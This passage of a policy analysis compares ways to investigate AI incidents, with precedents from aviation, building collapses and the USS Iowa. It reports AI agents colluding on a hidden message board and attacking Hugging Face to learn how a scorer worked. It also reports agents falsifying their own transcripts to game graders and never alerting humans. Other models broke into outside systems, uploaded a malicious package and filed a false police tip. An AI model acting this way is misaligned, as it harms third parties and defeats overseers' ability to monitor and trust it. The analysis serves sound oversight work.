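Whether a permanent team would have enough to do depends mainly on which events it investigates. The NTSB handles more than a thousand aviation accidents a year, most of them involving small private aircraft, and its investigators learn on these before they lead a major case. The cyber board took on only the largest incidents and produced about one report a year. An AI board that waited for disasters would also have too little to do. If it also examined near-misses, as Kara's reporting rules would allow, it would have more work and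 its staff would get more practice. It might also find faults before they hurt anyone.

Recruitment is a harder problem. Egan and colleagues assumed a salary of $190,000, near the top of the federal government's standard pay scale, but leading AI companies can pay researchers several times as much. If every regulator tried to hire its own AI specialists, many would fail, and others might end up with one or two people who had nobody to check their work. A single board would need fewer specialists in total, which is a strong argument for choosing it over separate teams.

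Supporters of permanent teams can reply that not every investigator has to be a leading AI researcher. Much of the work is preserving evidence, interviewing staff and comparing accounts, which people can learn in other industries. The NTSB gets much of its knowledge of particular products from the parties' engineers. Its own staff direct those engineers and check what they say. But somebody on the staff has to know enough to tell when a company's engineers are wrong. AECL's engineers seem to have believed it when they assured the hospital in Tyler that an overdose was impossible.

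A new board could also interfere with existing agencies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has pointed out that different departments already oversee AI uses in vehicles, aircraft, finance, health care and employment. NHTSA, the NTSB and an AI board could all investigate the same automated-car crash, and the manufacturer might receive several demands for the same data. The NTSB deals with this through a rule giving its investigations priority over those of other federal agencies. The main exception is that the FBI takes the lead if the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, finds that someone may have caused an accident deliberately.

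An AI board would need a similar rule, but the rule would be harder to apply. Investigators can often tell within days whether a bomb brought down an aircraft. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, it may take weeks to learn whether an outsider directed the agent, and until then neither the FBI nor the board would know whose case it was. Congress could let the board keep the technical evidence for both agencies until they knew. It could also leave incidents in cars and aircraft to the NTSB, and give the new board only those that no other agency has the power to investigate.

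## The case for outside researchers, and the Hugging Face investigation

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited three researchers from two non-profits to examine the records. At the time, Congress was debating who should investigate AI incidents. Supporters of using outside researchers argue that most people who can investigate a language model already work outside government, in non-profits, universities and specialist firms. They say a regulator could make sure these people get access when something goes wrong, rather than spend what could be years trying to hire them.

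Their usual example is METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has run risk-assessment pilots with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. For a report in May 2026, four of these companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a lot of unpublished information. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments or making up results. Few regulators have seen inside so many AI companies, and an investigator who has can tell whether a failure is new or common.

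A company can invite such researchers itself, as OpenAI did. This requires no new law, but the company decides what the researchers may see. The state could instead license outside organisations and guarantee their access by law. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act both rely on independent organisations to examine AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in Congress that federal independent auditing "makes a lot of sense", according to a reporter's notes quoted in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

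### What the agents did

In early July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some began leaving messages for each other on a shared internal service. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack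 on Hugging Face. These agents took control of parts of the company's production systems, read private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding more details by 24 July. OpenAI promised a review with external advisers and a public technical report. METR published a proposal for independent investigations of such incidents on 28 July and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day.

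### What OpenAI allowed the researchers to examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They began work at OpenAI's premises on the evening of the agreement. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August and again on 15–16 August, for six days in all.

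They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. Egan and colleagues estimate that one government AI specialist costs less than that per year. A regulator doing the same work would have to find the money or accept free computing from the company it was investigating.

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part;
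- what instructions they had;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- how they collaborated;
- whether the design of the test contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI had asked for the last one. It also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records the team read were from 7 July or later.

These limits kept the team from investigating the improvised message boards that agents had been using during training since May, or the agents' break-ins to more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The team also could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Its scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned repairs.

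About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The researchers could not run this model because, OpenAI told them, it had been deactivated and encrypted after the incident, and OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model used by the other 5 per cent or so. The researchers therefore had something close to grey-box access, with detailed logs but no way to repeat the behaviour in the model mainly responsible.

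### How the team checked for missing records

The main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and part of the message board. The researchers asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and a much fuller copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day.

They then tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking messages from the board at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them, so the researchers had been studying a minority of the relevant activity.

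After they said this in their draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, bringing the final set to roughly 1,300. This time they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them and found a likely author for six more. They estimated that they now had slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

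Any borrowed team could use this method if it has one fairly complete record to check the others against. The method would also help when a company isn't trying to hide anything, because OpenAI's first selection came from a keyword search for signs of the intrusion and still missed most of the agents involved.

Sometimes only the developer can find an incident. Anthropic had to scan about 481 million transcripts to identify four evaluations in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One of these incidents happened in January 2026, but the company did not discover it until August. An outside investigator would not have known which transcripts to request.

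### Using AI to read the records

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The three researchers could not read them all in six days, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched the full set for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or evading security checks, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The three read selected passages themselves and questioned nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not check everything.

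The AI agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

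GPT-5.6 Sol might also have lied in its analysis, because other copies of it had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have detected any. Using another developer's model might have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. The team thought that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

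The researchers also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, in which an agent had falsified the record of its own actions or their results. The agents' reasoning showed that they did this because they had wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way.

The alterations the team found were all small, obvious tests. It saw no sign that any agent had managed to erase earlier entries, but it could not rule out more skilful tampering. When NASA examined Toyota's throttle, it had to consider that a software fault might have left no trace. Investigators of AI agents also have to consider that the agents may have falsified the evidence, so they need at least one record that the agents could not access.

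Despite these problems, the team learned a good deal from the logs that tests from outside could not have shown. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data. The team found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

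### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI and the researchers both published on 26 August. OpenAI's report drew on the researchers' work, but they did not see the report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims.

The reports agree that the research model drove the attack, that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, and that the agents made little effort to deceive humans at OpenAI. They differ over why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI described the attack mainly as an attempt to steal the solutions. This fits a popular explanation of the incident. Common Dreams quoted Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, as saying it "happened because the model wanted to do well on an exam".

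The researchers found a more complicated motive. Within hours, well before the attack, the agents on the board had worked out how to generate the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. If this is right, OpenAI could not have prevented the attack just by guarding the answers better.

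The two reports also conflict over the altered records. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. The outside team found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and thought a grader would probably have used transcripts like these. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different set of logs, but neither report establishes whether they do.

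OpenAI's report went much further in explaining causes, because the company could examine how it had trained the model. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both become more common over time. Some of the probing attempts had succeeded and earned a reward, which made the model more likely to repeat them. In rare cases, agents had also learned to improvise ways of communicating. OpenAI thought this probably came from training that rewarded agents for collaborating through an official tool. This account comes closer to a root cause than anything in the outside report, but the outside researchers had no opportunity to test it.

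They also had no remit to investigate why OpenAI had missed the warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym tests, and the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop the tests. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, the day before the agents set up the message board they used in the attack. The company acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

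OpenAI also claimed that its new monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. CrowdStrike, a security company hired to assist OpenAI's lawyers, helped validate key findings, but the report does not specify which ones. Readers therefore have to rely largely on OpenAI for both the explanation of the incident and the claim about the new monitoring system.

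### The dispute over the terms

Critics welcomed the outside report but objected that OpenAI had controlled too much of the process. They thought the team was too small and its questions too narrow, and asked why it had not examined the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Some argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent. They pointed out that OpenAI could benefit from the publicity of an outside review while remaining free to end the arrangement or invite someone else next time. Several wanted the law to require access and editorial freedom similar to the NTSB's.

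The publication terms support part of this criticism. The researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version of the report. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

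OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the researchers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They also knew that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and wrote that this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and editing, though nobody outside the project can tell how much.

The researchers stood by their conclusions. They argued that bringing in independent people early, while OpenAI was still investigating, was very valuable, and they considered the exercise an excellent precedent. They also praised the company for answering questions and supplying more data when they asked. Platformer noted that OpenAI had let the researchers in voluntarily and had no legal obligation to publish this much detail.

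The three visits lend this reply some support. The outside team showed that the first set of transcripts it received was badly incomplete, and OpenAI then provided most of what was missing. The researchers learned only on the last visit that agents had successfully altered their transcripts, so a two-day investigation would have missed one of the most important findings. But OpenAI chose to extend the visits, and the team could not have required it to.

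Invited reviewers can also disagree with a company in public. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found in its original review that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The narrow scope at OpenAI is harder to overcome, because even an investigator willing to criticize the company can't report on records that it has placed off limits.

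### What a full investigation would need

METR set out its proposal the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, independent researchers would lead investigations of the most serious incidents or at least review them in depth. They would try to establish what drove the behaviour, how it arose in training, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. The table compares the access METR asked for with what the team had at OpenAI.

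| Access METR wants | What the team had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, with slightly over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
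| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None, because training was out of scope |
| Ablation tests, for the most thorough investigations | None |

In an ablation test, researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes. This could provide much stronger evidence of a cause than OpenAI's finding that cheating increased during training, since several other things may have changed at the same time. Retraining a large model is very expensive, and the developer would probably have to do it, with the investigators choosing what to remove and checking the result. A smaller model might be enough for a first test, though it might not develop the same behaviour.

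METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The investigation at OpenAI was of this narrower kind. It answered most of its seven questions reasonably well, but it did not find out why the model had learned to behave this way, which was outside its intended scope.

Experts borrowed from a national laboratory or from CAISSI would need the same access. A regulator with the right legal powers could demand it for them, whereas METR had to ask. The strongest arrangement might be for METR or a similar group to do the analysis under a regulator's authority.

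### What the government did

No government agency appears to have taken part in the technical investigation. The outside team had no members from government, and OpenAI credits CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research in its account of the response but mentions no public investigator. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. It is not clear what the FBI did next. The EU and Californian reporting rules that Kara criticised did not require an independent investigation.

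CAISSI would have been an obvious source of help, but it could not have demanded access itself. No US regulator had clear responsibility for an AI developer's internal tests, so none was clearly placed to borrow CAISSI's experts. The FBI could in principle have ordered technical help from CAISSI or a national laboratory under the Economy Act, but it would have looked first at whether anyone had committed a crime. Once it became clear that no human had directed the attack, criminal investigators might have had little reason to examine how OpenAI trained the model.

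### The auditors that six companies agreed to hire

From 2027 the largest AI companies may have outside investigators under contract before an incident occurs. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the Trump administration's AI task force to each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Faisal (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must also form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and that the auditor is supposed to do the same job from outside.

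The deadline puts into effect an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It is voluntary and carries no penalty for missing a date. The White House has considered making it binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

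It is still unclear whether the auditors will investigate incidents. The White House said their task is to "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). That could mean reviewing test results and safeguards at regular intervals, or it could include finding out why an agent broke into another company. Investigating a break-in would require much more access, perhaps to the model itself, its training records and months of logs.

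The companies also agreed on dates in January for standards on internal controls and for reviews by their boards, so they have an early chance to settle the question. They could commit to telling the auditor about every serious incident, guarantee it access to the models and training data, and let it publish its findings without their approval. If the contracts don't cover incidents, a company whose agents attack someone next year could again choose its own investigators and decide what they may examine.

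## Whether borrowed experts can arrive in time

An auditor already under contract could start work on the day a company reports an incident. A regulator that borrows experts has to find them and sign an agreement first. Critics of borrowing argue that the evidence may disappear before the team arrives. The strength of this objection depends on how much of the delay borrowing causes. An investigation can lose time at six stages: detection, reporting, agreement between the agencies, access (including any security clearances), analysis and publication.

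### Where the time goes

Detection is often the longest wait before an investigation starts, and borrowing experts does not shorten it. OpenAI took roughly a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own tests, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for much longer. PBS reported that the company reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs in July 2026 and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic did not find a fourth break-in, from January, until August.

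Companies may then be slow to tell anyone. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month to inform the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. But all three states define these incidents in essentially the same narrow way, and Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met the definition. Borrowing experts doesn't lengthen this stage either, but a regulator can't request them until it hears of the incident.

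The agreement between agencies is the only stage that borrowing adds. In the Toyota case, NHTSA and NASA had one about two months after members of Congress asked for the study. The team that reviewed the original approval of the Boeing 737 MAX started work about a month before its charter became official. Agencies can evidently move this fast when Congress and the press are watching. For an obscure incident, the agreement would probably take longer, because lawyers and budget officials at both agencies have to approve it.

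Any outside investigator needs access to the company's systems, so most of the delay at that stage would occur even without borrowing. A borrowed team may add to the delay, since each visiting expert needs an account, a place to work and perhaps a security clearance. A new high-level clearance can take several months. National laboratories have an advantage because many of their staff already hold one.

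Borrowing experts can lengthen or shorten the analysis. NASA's engineers spent part of their time learning how a Toyota throttle worked, which a specialist in car engines would already have known. But NHTSA had nobody who could have done the software analysis. Publication usually takes a little longer with two agencies, since both want to check the text, but in the Toyota case NASA's report came out only three weeks after the date on it.

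### NIST's investigations of collapsed buildings

Experts can also arrive promptly and still take years to finish, as NIST has done with collapsed buildings. NIST gained its powers to investigate them after the attack on the World Trade Center in September 2001. The Federal Emergency Management Agency supported a team of engineers who studied the ruins, but the team could not compel anyone to hand over documents or stop the city from selling the steel for scrap. When NIST began a fuller investigation in August 2002, it had only 236 pieces of steel to examine, well under 1 per cent of the steel in the towers.

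Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act that October. It lets NIST send a team within 48 hours, where practicable, of a building failure that killed many people or could have. The team may enter the site and preserve evidence, and NIST can issue subpoenas. Every team must include experts from outside NIST. NIST can recommend changes to building codes but cannot enforce them. It investigates on its own authority, without waiting for a regulator to ask for help.

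NIST used these powers after Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey block of flats in Surfside, Florida, collapsed on 24 June 2021 and killed 98 people. It began work within days but issued its final report five years later (NIST, 2026). *A deadly collapse at a Florida condo happened slowly over several weeks* (ABC News, 2026) summarises NIST's finding that two connections between the garage columns and the pool deck started to fail around the beginning of June. The rest of the deck could not take the extra load because the original design had provided less than half the strength the building code required in some places, and later work around the pool had added more weight.

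These cases involved physical evidence rather than software, which accounts for much of the time they took. At Champlain Towers, the team considered two dozen possible explanations of where and why the collapse began. It had to trace 40 years of alterations to a building whose original designers and builders had gone out of business. The investigators could not repeat the collapse, so they relied on photographs, interviews, materials tests and computer models.

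Staffing also caused delays. NIST decided not to hire new people for the World Trade Center investigation. In 2004 it paused work on a third building, 7 World Trade Center, so that the team could finish its report on the twin towers, and resumed in the autumn of 2005. The report on the third building appeared in November 2008, more than seven years after the collapse. A regulator that borrowed from CAISI could face a similar wait if the centre's few specialists were already busy with another incident.

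Lawmakers do not always wait for investigators to finish. Florida passed a law in 2022 that required condominium associations to hold enough money for major repairs. NIST released some findings before its final report, but the report came four years too late to inform that law.

People investigating AI incidents can avoid some of these problems. They can run a model thousands of times in a day, if they have it, and can use other AI systems to search the records. But they have less time before the evidence disappears, because a company may automatically delete a log after 30 days, while rubble can stay in a warehouse for years.

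### How long the investigations took

The table gives the time from the event to the start of each investigation, and from the start to the main report.

| Investigation | Who investigated | Event to start | Start to main report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | METR and Redwood Research, at OpenAI's invitation | 2 to 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Original approval of the 737 MAX | Mostly borrowed experts | About 7 weeks after the second crash | About 5 months |
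| 2003 blackout | Joint US–Canadian task force | 1 day | Just under 8 months |
| Breach of Microsoft's cloud | Cyber Safety Review Board | About 3 months | About 8 months |
| Toyota's throttle | NASA, for NHTSA | No single event | Just over 10 months |
| Redesign of the 737 MAX | FAA staff and borrowed experts | About 2 months after the second crash | 18 months |
| Uber's automated car | NTSB | About 1 day | 20 months |
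| World Trade Center towers | NIST | 11 months | Just over 3 years |
| Champlain Towers South | NIST | A few days | 5 years |

The investigations differed too much in size for a strict comparison, but permanent investigators do not appear to finish sooner. The NTSB took 20 months to investigate a single car crash, about twice as long as NASA took to examine Toyota's throttle. Permanent investigators do seem to start sooner. The NTSB and NIST reached Tempe and Surfside almost immediately, while the teams with borrowed members that examined the 737 MAX began about two months after the second crash. For an AI incident, starting quickly may matter more than the total time taken.

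### The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October 2026

Two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October show how late an investigation of an AI system could start. One was the false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip on 18 July while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October.

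The police called the delay unacceptable. They had not known about the tip, because it had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators. A 72-hour reporting deadline running from discovery would have cut six days from the 81-day delay. The rest of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report.

In the other incident, an Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications on a real State Department website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered them in late September and contacted the department on 8 October, when the May application was more than four months old. If the company had noticed that application in May, it might have prevented the other 19.

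That possibility is one reason why delay does more harm with AI than with a collapsed tower, which cannot fall again. A company may run many copies of a model, and each can repeat the mistake until somebody finds it. A developer may also replace the model before investigators can examine it. By September Anthropic was already comparing Mythos 5, a model involved in one of the July disclosures, with its successor, Mythos 5.1. A ten-month study like NASA's might describe a model that few people still used, although its findings about training could apply to newer models.

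Neither October incident did much damage. The State Department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the real-world impact of these and similar cases as minimal. Anthropic could partly explain the false tip from its own records. It had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. An investigator who arrived after Anthropic had deleted those instructions might not have been able to tell whether Claude had disobeyed them.

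After these disclosures, the White House's AI task force told companies that reporting incidents immediately was "not optional". Curi and colleagues noted that the task force did not specify a penalty. According to Hoefer, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. A good process could shorten the reporting stage considerably, but companies would still have to detect the incidents themselves.

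### When evidence is lost: a worked example

In this example, the delays in detection and notice match those of the false police tip, and the other numbers are illustrative. Suppose that an AI agent takes a harmful action on day 0. The developer keeps full logs for 90 days and replaces the model on day 150 without keeping a runnable copy. The developer detects the incident on day 72 and informs the regulator on day 81. The regulator then needs 42 days to sign an agreement with a national laboratory, and the experts need another 14 days to get access.

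The borrowed experts start work on day 137. The developer deleted the logs of the incident on day 90, so the experts cannot reconstruct what the agent did. They can still test the model to try to reproduce the behaviour, but they will lose access to it after 13 days.

The outcome depends on whether somebody secures the logs before the developer deletes them. Here, detection takes 72 days, notice takes 9 and securing the evidence takes 56. The total is 137 days, which is 47 days longer than the 90-day retention period.

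A preservation order, which is a legal demand that a company keep specified evidence, would prevent this loss of evidence. The regulator can issue one without borrowed experts. Suppose the order takes two days and reaches the developer on day 83. The logs still exist, with a week to spare, and the developer must also keep a working copy of the model. The experts still arrive on day 137, but they lose no evidence by arriving late.

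The regulator and the laboratory can instead shorten the wait for the experts by signing a standing agreement that settles the terms before any incident. NASA already uses umbrella agreements like this and adds a short annex for each new task. Suppose the regulator can sign an annex in three days. If access still takes 14 days, the experts start on day 98, which gives them 52 days with the model but is eight days too late for the logs. If the developer has also agreed to the access terms in advance, and access takes only two days, the experts start on day 86 and have four days to copy the logs.

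| Arrangement | Experts start | Logs of the incident | Time to test the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agreement, no preservation order | Day 137 | Lost | 13 days |
| New agreement, preservation order on day 83 | Day 137 | Saved | No fixed limit |
| Standing agreement with the laboratory only | Day 98 | Lost | 52 days |
| Standing agreement, with access agreed in advance | Day 86 | Saved, with 4 days to spare | 64 days |

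If a regulator could have only one of these measures, it should choose the preservation order, because a standing agreement saves the logs only if everything goes to plan. Neither would help if the developer took 100 days to detect the incident, since the logs would already be gone. Only a longer retention period would solve that. With the same 90-day limit, a developer in the visa case would have lost its logs of the May application but kept those from August.

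Real companies may keep some records for longer than this. Anthropic found the January break-in in its own evaluation transcripts seven months later, so it had not deleted them. Records of customers' use are more likely to have a short retention limit. Even when the logs survive, investigators may still lack access to the model. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had detailed logs but could not run the main model. A preservation order should therefore require the developer to keep the model usable, along with the software and settings needed to run it.

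US law already has a similar tool for communications records. The Stored Communications Act lets the government require an email or cloud provider to keep existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while it seeks a court order. An AI developer's internal test records may fall outside that law, and no US agency has a general power to preserve evidence of AI incidents. Regulators of particular products have their own powers, which they could use on the day they hear of an incident.

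Agencies also need to practice using their standing agreements. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers run drills to prepare for incidents. A regulator could join one to see how long its borrowed experts take to get accounts, access the logs and start the model. This would reveal a missing signature or clearance before it could delay a real investigation.

### Whether a fast investigation is a shallow one

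Investigators who hurry may get the cause wrong. Anthropic published its first account of the three break-ins on 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to start looking. Anthropic said it had told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, and that Claude had therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise. On this account, the main failure was a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner, which had left the internet connected.

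Six weeks later, on 9 September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. Its fast search had missed the transcripts containing the fourth break-in. More careful analysis also suggested that the models had played down evidence that the systems were real. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems had installed it. The company re-ran the model from points partway through the transcript and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model still went ahead in most tests, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

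Anthropic blamed its earlier mistake on wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. It acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements to judge whether they thought the systems were real. Even the longer investigation did not find a single root cause. METR's independent study of the same incidents has an initial, extendable term of eight weeks, compared with the six days its researchers spent at OpenAI.

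The British AI Security Institute's investigation of its own tests also took longer than its first report. On 4 August the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, alongside an independent report. Assessing what the actions revealed about the model took 80 days longer than describing them.

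Yet the quick disclosures were useful. Fortune reported that OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. Had OpenAI waited for its full technical report on 26 August, Anthropic might have started searching five weeks later, and the organisations it had attacked would probably have remained unaware for longer. In Australia, OpenAI did wait until it had completed its internal investigation, and it later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

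A longer investigation may also be incomplete. NASA spent ten months on Toyota's throttle and left several software tests unfinished. If borrowed experts have to return to their own agency on a fixed date, they may drop the slowest tests, which in an AI case could be the ones that examine training. The regulator could reduce this risk by writing an extension into the initial agreement, as Anthropic and METR did.

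Established investigators often deal with the conflict by publishing in stages. The NTSB usually issues a preliminary report within weeks of an aviation accident and determines the probable cause much later. The task force on the 2003 blackout published an interim report after three months. A borrowed team could likewise release the dates, the model's instructions and a record of the model's actions as soon as the team had checked them. It should take longer to explain why the model acted as it did, since that was the part of Anthropic's first account that turned out to be wrong.

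## Who the borrowed experts answer to

A borrowed team can arrive in time, work carefully and still reach an answer that suits somebody. Its members take their question from the regulator and their salaries from the lending body, and the same political leaders may control both. Investigators may need independence from four parties:

- the company whose product failed;
- the regulator, whose own decisions may have contributed to the failure;
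- political leaders, who may prefer a particular answer;
- the lending body, which has its own customers, budget and reputation to protect.

Few teams have been independent of all four. NASA did not depend on Toyota for money, but the NHTSA officials who directed its study had overseen earlier inquiries that cleared the electronics. Most members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review came from outside the FAA, but several of the foreign authorities that lent them had accepted the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX, so they had their own decisions to defend.

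### The explosion aboard the USS Iowa

The clearest case of borrowed experts undermining an official finding followed an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. On 19 April 1989, five bags of propellant ignited in the open breech of a 16-inch gun, killing 47 sailors. The Navy investigated, although it had also trained the crew, stored the powder and declared the ship fit for service. In September it announced that the gun's captain, Clayton Hartwig, who had died in the explosion, had most probably caused it on purpose.

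GAO's *Battleships* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the Navy's two main kinds of evidence. The first was an FBI psychological analysis that portrayed Hartwig as capable of such an act. The second was unfamiliar material that Navy engineers had found on the rotating band, a metal ring around the base of the shell. The engineers first thought it was the remains of an electronic timer, but by October they had dropped that theory and proposed a chemical device made of calcium hypochlorite (a pool disinfectant), brake fluid and steel wool.

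Members of Congress asked the GAO to check this work. The analysis was too technical for the GAO's auditors, so on the advice of two other federal bodies, the GAO turned to Sandia National Laboratories, part of the Department of Energy. Sandia had some connection to the Navy, because it designs components for nuclear weapons, including the Navy's, but the Navy did not choose it or write its instructions. The GAO asked Sandia to examine the shell for traces of a detonator, test the stability of the powder, and review the scope and methods of the Navy's technical investigation.

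Sandia's final report, published in GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991), undermined most of the chemical theory. At the front of the rotating band, Sandia opened grooves that a seal had protected from the blast and found the same steel wool fibres. It also found them on the shells from the two neighbouring guns, which had not exploded. Calcium and chlorine were common throughout the turret. The chemicals that the Navy had attributed to brake fluid were ingredients of a cleaning fluid that the Navy had used in large quantities to free the jammed shell.

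Sandia did this with poor evidence. The Navy and the FBI had already examined every piece of the band that Sandia received, and the Navy could not supply the fibre that was central to its case, the only one with an unusually high calcium reading. The Navy had also lost the other two shells. They reappeared only in November 1990, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The USS Iowa Tragedy*. In its first report, in May 1990, Sandia could neither prove nor disprove that there had been a device.

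Sandia also looked for an accidental cause. The gun crew used a mechanical rammer to load the shell at about 14 feet per second, and then the powder bags at only one or two. Sandia calculated from gouges left by the rammer's chain that the rammer had gone about 24 inches too far and squeezed the bags against the shell. The Navy had put the distance at 21 inches and ruled out impact as a cause. But its ramming tests had used bags of wooden pellets, with powder only at the ends.

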